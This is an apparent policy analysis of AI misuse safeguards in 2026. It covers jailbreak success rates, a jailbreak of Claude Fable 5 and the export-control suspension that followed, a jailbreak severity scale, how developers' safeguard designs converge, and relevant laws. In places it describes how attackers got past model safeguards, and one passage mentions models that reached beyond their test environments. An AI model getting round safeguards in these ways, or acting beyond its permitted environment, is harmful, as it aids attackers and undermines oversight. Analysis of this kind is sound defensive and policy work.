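FAR.AI's own research shows how easy it is to switch models. The researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful test requests, and open-weight models to rate them because closed models often refused. FAR.AI had already reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every domain tested.

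People can also get around restrictions on specialized tools by using a weakly protected general model. SecureBio asked a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. It scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, exceeding the published results in some cases. A scientist whom a tool's developer turned away might therefore be able to build a similar tool with a capable model that didn't refuse.

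The developer with the weakest safeguards matters much less if its model can't give dangerous help. In August 2025 OpenAI trained a version of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reported that this version still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its High threshold in biology. Someone who removed gpt-oss's safeguards would have gained little that was both new and dangerous.

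That protection declines as weaker models catch up. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Strong safeguards on a new closed model can therefore delay attackers by a few months, even if the open models have almost no protection. That is long enough for defenders to patch a lot of software, but too short to develop and test most vaccines.

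The delay doesn't excuse the developers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were their companies' flagship models when FAR.AI broke their safeguards. But FAR.AI didn't measure how much the models' answers would actually help an attacker, so its results don't show how much help an attacker would lose by using Grok instead of Fable 5.

A developer's safeguards can also be weak in one domain and strong in another. Someone could have cheaply gotten help with a cyberattack from Grok 4.5, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model in biology. Even allowing for the grader's misses, the biology safeguards were probably harder to break than the overall price of jailbreaking the model suggests.

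Filtering the training data could limit the damage from open-weight models. In October 2026 AISI assessed this method for protein models and found it effective and selective, but the effect may not last if someone trains the model further. A determined laboratory might restore what the developer left out, though a beginner probably couldn't.

Some attackers give up after the first refusal, and others reveal themselves while looking for a weaker model. Each attempt on a well-monitored service gives its developer a chance to identify the user and warn other companies. Anthropic did this after it banned the platform behind the chikungunya research. A warning helps only if the recipient can recognize the same people under new accounts and is willing to act.

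## What did the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 show?

Companies warn one another about weak safeguards as well as about suspicious users. In June 2026 Amazon warned Anthropic and the US government about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the model was suspended a day later. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no agreed way to measure its severity.

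### From release to withdrawal

On June 9 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stricter safeguards. Fable 5's system card described its cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible to break, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the release and that the government did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

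Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing the new model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. They suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios.

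Anthropic and the White House describe June 12 differently. Anthropic's side says officials called at about 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took part in three calls. He defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to withdraw the model.

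At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a government license before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded losing access at 9:59 p.m.

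The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The government's case

Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The fullest public explanation came a day later from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued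 that a way around the safeguards had to be serious because Anthropic itself had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon.

This is a reasonable argument. Anthropic had held Mythos back because of the damage hackers could do with it, and only the safeguards made Fable different. Officials also had to decide before anyone knew how far the jailbreak reached. A pause of a few days would interrupt customers' work, but if Fable stayed available, attackers could use it to find new flaws and would keep what they found. The National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings, and officials believed they had proof.

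But the order doesn't fit this reasoning well. Because it restricted access by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak if Anthropic had been able to check passports. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had looser safeguards and so had much less need for a jailbreak.

Officials may have had reasons other than the jailbreak. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable's release. By then, Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users that the government had approved. Because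 officials may have had these other motives, we can't infer from the episode how bad a jailbreak must be before the government acts.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. He also said that this kind of letter did not need the review by other departments that a license application gets.

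### Testing Anthropic's defense

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present.

The best outside evidence that the jailbreak was narrow comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to read Amazon's report. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested code with published flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. They got results by making requests that defenders make every day and then doing manual work themselves. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*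 describes a much worse workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

Moussouris's account is more convincing because it is specific and she had read the report. But Anthropic chose her, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen it. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. They would probably not have agreed if a simple request had been enough to get around the old ones completely.

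A narrow jailbreak can still be more dangerous in cybersecurity than in biology. One that only let users find unknown flaws in widely used software could lead to many break-ins.

Anthropic's claim that the flaws were minor was fair but incomplete. Anthropic first described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which left out the planted ones. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days later, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Researchers can use known and planted flaws to check whether a safeguard fails, because they already know the right answers, but such flaws are much less useful for finding out how much harm the failure could do.

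Anthropic's best argument was that other models could do the same as Fable 5. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) says about 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, though Moussouris notes that her colleagues hadn't read the report. If the argument was right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to GPT-5.5 and got the same help.

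However, weak and strong models can both find easy flaws, so this comparison doesn't show what Fable 5 would have found in harder code. A better test would have used the same kind of request on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, but Anthropic reports no such test in either post. It says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That describes Amazon's results well but doesn't show what a more ambitious attacker could have got.

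AISI has repeatedly found universal jailbreaks, which is good evidence that perfect resistance isn't achievable. But a developer that can't prevent every jailbreak can still pause a model while it fixes one. Officials say that on June 12 they asked only for this. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that the government later insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

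Anthropic also said it relied on monitoring to detect successful attacks quickly and shut them down. It did not say in either of its posts whether that monitoring had detected the jailbreak before Amazon reported it. If it had, that would be good evidence for the company's layered approach.

### When is a safeguard good enough?

Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by arguing that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The administration thought one serious bypass justified withdrawing the model until Anthropic fixed the bypass. The administration's standard would be harder for any developer to meet.

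If only universal jailbreaks count against a model, a developer can release it once skilled testers have failed to find one, and keep selling it while fixing smaller problems. Based on the results FAR.AI published that July, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have met this standard, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed it. But a company that does little testing, and lets few outsiders do any, could pass because nobody has looked hard enough. The standard would also allow a narrow jailbreak that lets users find dangerous new flaws. And since Anthropic expects someone to find universal jailbreaks eventually, developers would still need a rule for what to do when that happens.

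A standard that requires developers to withdraw a model after any serious bypass would cover a narrow but dangerous jailbreak, but how long the model is unavailable would depend on what counts as "serious". Suppose testers find a new bypass every month and each takes two weeks to repair. The model would be unavailable for 168 days a year, nearly half the time, if all 12 bypasses counted as serious, but for only two weeks if one did.

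Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It probably would if a jailbreak like Amazon's counted as serious, since Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to something similar. A standard limited to bypasses that give attackers substantial new abilities would not necessarily have that effect.

A very strict standard could also make safeguards worse. If one report could shut down a product, developers would have less reason to invite outside testers, and rivals would have more reason to send such reports to the government. Amazon is an unlikely example of such a rival, since it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Developers would also be tempted to block anything that resembles hacking, including the work of honest programmers.

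The administration did not apply its standard to every model. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. It makes sense to ask for stronger safeguards on a more capable model, but by that reasoning the jailbreak mattered only if it gave access to abilities that weaker models lack, and the public evidence doesn't show that it did.

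### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report, and says it stops that technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This is a good result against one known technique, but it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a different technique with the same aim.

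Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behavior would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic conceded that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. These requests are rerouted to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase when it announced the change, so we can't tell how much work the change disrupted.

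The arrangement is slightly odd because Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5 blocks a request, could also find every flaw described in Amazon's report. A user may therefore get the same help from Opus, unless its own safeguards intervene. The classifier is useful mainly if the technique could also have uncovered flaws that Opus would miss, and Anthropic hasn't shown that it could.

In a July 2026 post, Anthropic said it wanted Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block work that mostly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits. It classed finding flaws that other tools can already find as "low-risk dual use" and said it would like to allow much of it. Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of this work as a safety margin, which it made wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

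In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos, so they depend on public models that now refuse more of their work. She also thinks every American developer is under pressure to overblock to avoid becoming the next target of export controls. That is plausible, but she offers no measurements from other companies.

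### Responses from governments and rivals

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

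An executive order of June 2 had already called for developers to voluntarily share powerful models with the government before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share them. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

Some members of Congress objected to the method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not designed the export laws for models that people use over the internet.

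In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI continued to expand its own program by giving vetted security companies and researchers a more capable and more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Defenders who had lost access to Mythos now had another reason to apply to the program, though nothing suggests that OpenAI released the model because of the suspension.

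The order from Washington cut off foreign customers in allied and adversary countries alike. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that governments and companies abroad might decide not to depend on American AI. If they move to open-weight models, the developers' classifiers and bans won't cover them.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to help decide which to fix first. No equivalent existed for jailbreaks in June. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, in July.

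The scale runs from 0, for findings that are merely informative, to 4, for critical ones, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. To set the level, reviewers add up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

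Reviewers can raise the final level if the total seems too low, for example because the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. This partly answers the worry about narrow jailbreaks, since one dangerous result can be enough for a high rating.

The first score matters most, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is rated 0 however easy or widespread it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would be rated 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

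If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would also rate 0. The draft therefore supports Anthropic's side of the June dispute, which is a good reason for others to help write the final version. The draft also has the same weakness as Google's comparison with its rivals: when one developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models get lower severity ratings. Reviewers would still have to decide whether to rate the answers a tester happened to get or the worst ones the same technique could produce, which is what Anthropic and the government needed to know in June.

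In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system that also considers capability gains, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). OpenAI helped found the Forum but was not among the partners Anthropic named in June, so the largest developers are more likely to all adopt this version.

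## Is the shared design a standard or an imitation?

If the largest developers all adopt the Forum's rating system for jailbreaks, they will share one more practice that no law requires. Their safeguards may be so similar because each developer independently found the right way to guard a model, or because they imitated one another. Their agreement is much better evidence for the design in the first case.

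Suppose a developer studying the problem for itself chooses layered safeguards 70% of the time if they are the right design and 30% of the time if they aren't. Three developers choosing independently are then about 13 times as likely (0.7³ ÷ 0.3³) to all choose layered safeguards if the design is right as they are if it's wrong. If two of the three copied the other, only one choice was independent, and the ratio falls to about 2.3 (0.7 ÷ 0.3).

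### Four explanations for the resemblance

In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 work, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (2000) argue that sensible managers make organizations in the same field more alike even as they try to change them, and describe three pressures that cause this.

Coercion comes from governments and from other organizations that a company depends on. Copying happens when a company can't tell what works and so imitates one that seems successful. Professional norms spread through people who have had the same training, read the same research and belong to the same associations, and so tend to solve problems the same way wherever they work.

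DiMaggio and Powell link each pressure to conditions that strengthen it, and all of these conditions apply to AI developers. The developers depend on a few suppliers and cloud companies, their technology is poorly understood, and their safety researchers form a small community.

Any of the three pressures could explain the shared design even if the safeguards didn't work. A fourth explanation, which does require them to work, is that developers face the same problem and layered safeguards are the best solution anyone has found. Developers would then choose similar designs even if they had never seen each other's.

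The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Who moves first | How deep adoption goes | What happens when rules change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Companies that a government or important partner can punish | As deep as the authority checks | Safeguards tighten or loosen with the rules |
| Copying | A respected leader, with others following once its method is public | Visible features spread faster than performance | Little, until the leader changes course |
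| Professional norms | Companies with many specialists from the same community | Deep wherever those specialists have influence | Little, because the staff keep their methods |
| Same best solution | The company whose model first becomes dangerous | As deep as the danger warrants | Little, unless the danger changes too |

### Testing the predictions

The biology safeguards of 2025 fit well with the idea that developers were responding to a common problem. Bengio and colleagues name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having strengthened their protections. These companies also had some of the strongest models, so they would have been among the first to reach the point where tests couldn't rule out serious misuse.

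OpenAI and Anthropic began using their biology monitors within about a month of each other. That is very little time to design, train and test such a system, so neither company is likely to have copied the other's monitor after it launched. OpenAI could still have learned from the classifier paper Anthropic published in January.

Government pressure came earlier but was less specific. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained promises on safety and security from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists these promises. Eight more companies joined that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as steps to take as the administration moved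 "urgently on regulatory action", so the companies had reason to expect rules if they did nothing.

This may explain why so many companies made promises, but not why three of them added special biology safeguards two years later, when no American law required them. Their models' growing abilities are a better explanation.

In cybersecurity, the three companies opened trusted-access programs within six months of one another, each alongside a model it considered unusually good at security work. The timing again suggests that they were responding to a common problem. But Google came last, and its rules on login methods and resale closely match its rivals'. Google may have copied them, or its security staff may have written the same rules any security professional would.

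If developers are copying one another, their safeguards should look more alike than they perform. FAR.AI found this pattern when it broke two of four flagship models with few resources. But a company can also understand the right solution and choose not to spend the effort and money it requires. AISI's finding that effort and money explain most of the differences supports this explanation. SpaceXAI's results also count against pure imitation, because Grok 4.5 was much harder to break in biology than in cybersecurity. A company that wanted only to appear safe would have had little reason to protect one area better than the other.

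Teachers who suspect copying look for identical mistakes, since two good students may both write the right answer. Similarly, shared design choices are stronger evidence of imitation when the problem doesn't require them. Anthropic and OpenAI differ on several such choices, including whether the first filter detects sensitive topics or jailbreaks, and how they divide danger into levels. These differences suggest that each company did much of its own thinking.

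In early 2026, AISI's automated attack got past both companies' classifiers, which is one possible example of an identical mistake. If both systems failed for the same reason, they might have inherited a flaw from the same research, but the weakness might also be common to language models.

The prediction about rule changes is the hardest to test because several governments acted at once. President Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). His June executive order on voluntary reviews gave the government no power to approve or block a release (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). If companies had kept their safeguards because of federal rules, they should have loosened them during this period, but they added more.

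State and European rules were tightening over the same period, though, and the federal government applied pressure without a formal rule. Ten days after the order, it used export controls against Anthropic. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Coercion is therefore a weak explanation for the biology safeguards of 2025 but a much stronger one for what companies did in cybersecurity after June 2026.

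The shared design probably has several causes. Developers faced the same problem, which explains the design's outline and when the leading companies adopted it. Professional exchange and copying explain many of the details, and government pressure explains most of the paperwork. If this account is right, the agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI is stronger evidence for the design than one company's choice would be, but weaker than two independent choices.

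### How practices travel between companies

The Frontier Model Forum is the most visible channel for cooperation between developers. Four companies founded it in July 2023, the same month they made their promises to the Biden administration. Government pressure and professional cooperation were connected from the start, so their effects are hard to separate.

The Forum publishes reports on what it regards as good practice, so a company new to the subject can start with a list of safeguards instead of inventing its own. But the founders' methods are likely to shape any consensus the Forum describes. When the Forum reports agreement on classifiers or layered defense, companies may have reached that agreement independently, or the reports may be helping to create it.

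Outside testers also carry information between developers. AISI has tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and SecureBio runs the same biology questions on models from several companies. A tester that breaks one company's filter knows what to try on the next. This can spread real improvements, because each developer learns where its own system fails, which it couldn't learn by reading about a rival's system.

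However, if every developer relies on the same testers and prepares for the same 542 biology questions, all of them may improve on those questions and overlook the same gap elsewhere. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping questions secret and changing them often, although changing them makes it harder to compare results over time.

Published research spreads designs most widely, since any developer can read it. Cunningham and colleagues' paper compared Anthropic's classifiers with OpenAI's, so at least some researchers study their competitors' designs. OpenAI first monitored activations in a released model several months after that paper described Anthropic's probes. The timing is consistent with copying, but researchers had studied probes for years, and OpenAI could have had the same idea independently.

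A paper usually leaves out much of what makes a safeguard work. Anthropic has explained how it trains a classifier from a written constitution, but a competitor would still need good training examples, sensible thresholds and people to repair the system after each new attack. A company could copy the method faithfully and still get a much weaker filter. This may be one reason safeguards with the same name perform so differently.

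Business contracts are a fourth channel, and the closest to DiMaggio and Powell's idea of dependence. A cloud company that wants to sell Claude has to accommodate Anthropic's conditions. Amazon, for example, runs Anthropic's enterprise safeguards on Bedrock. It has a commercial reason to use this design even if it doesn't think the design is the best one.

### Did misuse safeguards spread because they avoid the argument about misalignment?

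Developers disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe through its own faulty aims, but they can agree on misuse safeguards without settling that question. They can all accept that criminals want to break into banks, whatever they believe about a model's aims. A company can also add a classifier to a finished product without changing how it thinks about the model.

The developers' statements differ widely in tone. Anthropic warned potential investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a leaked prospectus described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The warning is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies list every serious danger in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and it doesn't distinguish misalignment from misuse.

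Elsewhere, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

Other companies' leaders speak more about trust and reliability. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said developers wanted to give people confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend", as The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported. At the same meeting, according to Basu, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Neither remark includes an estimate of the danger or shows whether the speaker thinks a catastrophe is likely.

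Both men were at the White House to sign an agreement that covers misalignment as well as misuse. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, developers should monitor their models' alignment and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. The Hitavada noted that the companies agreed to the safeguards despite disagreeing about the scale of the risks.

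The accord is a problem for the theory that companies could agree on misuse safeguards only because these avoid the argument about misalignment. If that were right, they should have struggled to agree on controls for misalignment itself. They didn't, probably because recent incidents had made the argument less important. Several signatories had just disclosed that their own models had reached beyond test environments, and a company can want to prevent another such incident without believing that AI may destroy humanity.

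Real incidents aren't always necessary either, since developers added the biology safeguards as a precaution. FAR.AI's results show that agreement about a danger hasn't produced equal protection against it.

The theory therefore explains why misuse safeguards met so little resistance, but not how well companies built them. Commercial incentives may also have reduced resistance. A bank has an obvious reason to prefer a supplier that catches stolen keys, while few customers can tell whether a model is well aligned.

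### What would make the design a standard?

A fire door shows what a full standard involves. A document describes how to build and test the door. The door must hold back a fire for a stated time, such as 30 minutes, and an outside laboratory burns samples to check. A builder who installs an unapproved door can fail an inspection. A committee revises the document as materials improve.

The same five tests can apply to misuse safeguards: whether they have a written specification, a measurable threshold, outside checks, consequences for developers that fall short and a way to revise the rules. A de facto standard may lack some of these, and each missing one reduces what a customer learns from hearing that a developer follows the standard.

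The measurable bar is the hardest to write, because the result depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who used prompt injection, which means feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards, still succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would have had about a 6.7% chance of success:

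1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067

This system would meet a requirement to stop 90% of attacks if testers tried each attack once, but would fall far short if they tried each one ten times. The rule would also have to specify how skilled the attackers are, what counts as a harmful answer and how many legitimate requests the system may block. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard specifies some of these details, but no government has adopted it.

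The main laws and agreements compare as follows:

| | Written specification | Measurable bar | Outside checking | Consequence for falling short | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Examples of safeguards; the developer chooses | Each developer sets its own risk criteria | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Possible fines under the EU's AI Act | The EU's AI Office can encourage updates |
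| California SB 53 | The developer's own published framework | None in common | No required audit | Fines | Yearly review of the framework |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer's own published framework | None in common | No required audit | Fines | Lawmakers can amend the act |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's own plans | None in common | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Breach of state law | Lawmakers can amend the act |
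| White House accord | Four layers of controls and audits | Minimum internal standards due January 31, 2027 | An outside auditor or evaluator | None in law | Regular meetings of the companies |

### Which rules require the safeguards?

The EU code comes closest to requiring the shared design. Signing it is optional, but it gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to appropriate safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. Its examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse some requests, and limiting access to vetted users.

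Those are three of the four parts described throughout the literature, but they are only examples, so the company can choose which to use. A developer could in principle leave one out and argue that its other safeguards are enough. It could also adopt a better method without waiting for officials to rewrite the code.

California's SB 53 regulates developers' plans more than their safeguards. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a plan that describes, among other things, how it reduces catastrophic risks and how far it uses outside assessors. The law doesn't say the plan must include a classifier. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law took effect in January 2026, and it also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days.

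SB 53 requires developers to follow their published plans, which gives it more force than a law that required only publication. A developer that promises to screen all biology traffic and then stops can be in breach. But this also gives developers a reason to make vague promises like Google's, which leave a regulator little to enforce.

New York takes much the same approach. The Paypers reports that from January 1, 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales, so bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

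Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The other two states have no such requirement, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to impose one. How much the audits reveal will depend on whether auditors try to break the safeguards or mainly compare a company's conduct with its own plan. A company that perfectly followed a weak plan could pass the second kind of audit.

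The state laws resemble other rules for general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues found in late 2025 that the few governance frameworks set up by governments and international organizations focused largely on transparency and risk assessment. Officials who don't yet know which safeguards work can learn from published plans without forcing a bad choice on every developer. Such laws give the public information but don't guarantee that it will be protected.

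### The White House accord

The accord asks for more than the state laws in some ways. Mascellino describes four layers. Companies should have internal controls for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and an internal team should check that they work. An independent outsider should also assess the controls, and a board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

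An outside auditor would have to test the controls' performance to assess whether they work, and California doesn't require such testing. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu describes it as a formal version of self-regulation.

It also covers only its signatories: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, have not signed it.

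The companies had no deadlines until December 3, when they agreed on several with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

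The minimum standards could give misuse safeguards the measurable bar they lack, or they could add very little. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards. The White House's description of the controls, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, also emphasizes alignment and models that enter other systems unexpectedly. A company might satisfy that description by watching its own agents closely while doing nothing new about human attackers.

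In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) makes the related complaint that the accord leaves companies largely free to decide what their safeguards should look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

Panjabi describes an alternative from his own experience. In 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to activate the government's emergency response by briefing the president. His team had already defined an emergency as sustained spread from person to person. They checked records from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases and advised waiting.

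Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI, each paired with an action. One would be evidence that someone without advanced training had used a model to solve laboratory problems that normally need an expert's judgment. To detect this, he wants independent evaluators to test models before release instead of relying on companies' voluntary disclosures. This trigger would be easier to check than a promise to manage risk responsibly. But it concerns what people can do with a model, so a separate standard would still be needed for how well safeguards stop them.

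The accord's supporters can reply that it was meant only as a beginning. The Hitavada quotes Zuckerberg calling it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called it a start. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows for turning the measures into law later. These provisions offer a real way to revise the rules, but the companies that meet would themselves have to obey any stricter standard they wrote.

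### Industry custom in court

A practice can have legal force even if no statute requires it. In an American negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. To decide what care was reasonable, courts often look at what others in the same business do. If most leading developers screen biology requests and one doesn't, a lawyer can argue that it knew of a practical precaution and skipped it.

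Custom doesn't decide the question, however. In the classic case, *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia toward New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The court considered whether the tugs' owner was at fault because neither tug had a working radio. With one, the crews could have heard the weather forecast and taken shelter.

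Radios were not yet customary equipment on tugs. Only one company supplied them to its tugs, while others left the matter to their crews, and the crews' own sets on these tugs were out of order. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, still held the owner liable, because a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable and offered great protection. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts "must in the end say what is required".

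Under the ruling, an AI developer may not be able to defend itself by showing that its safeguards were as good as everyone else's. Even a precaution that only one or two companies take may become the standard for reasonable care if it is cheap and works well.

Hand later expressed the idea as a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

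B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Most safeguards reduce a danger without removing it, so P is best read as the reduction in probability. Suppose a classifier costs a developer $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected saving is 0.01 × $5 billion, or $50 million a year, so omitting the classifier would look careless.

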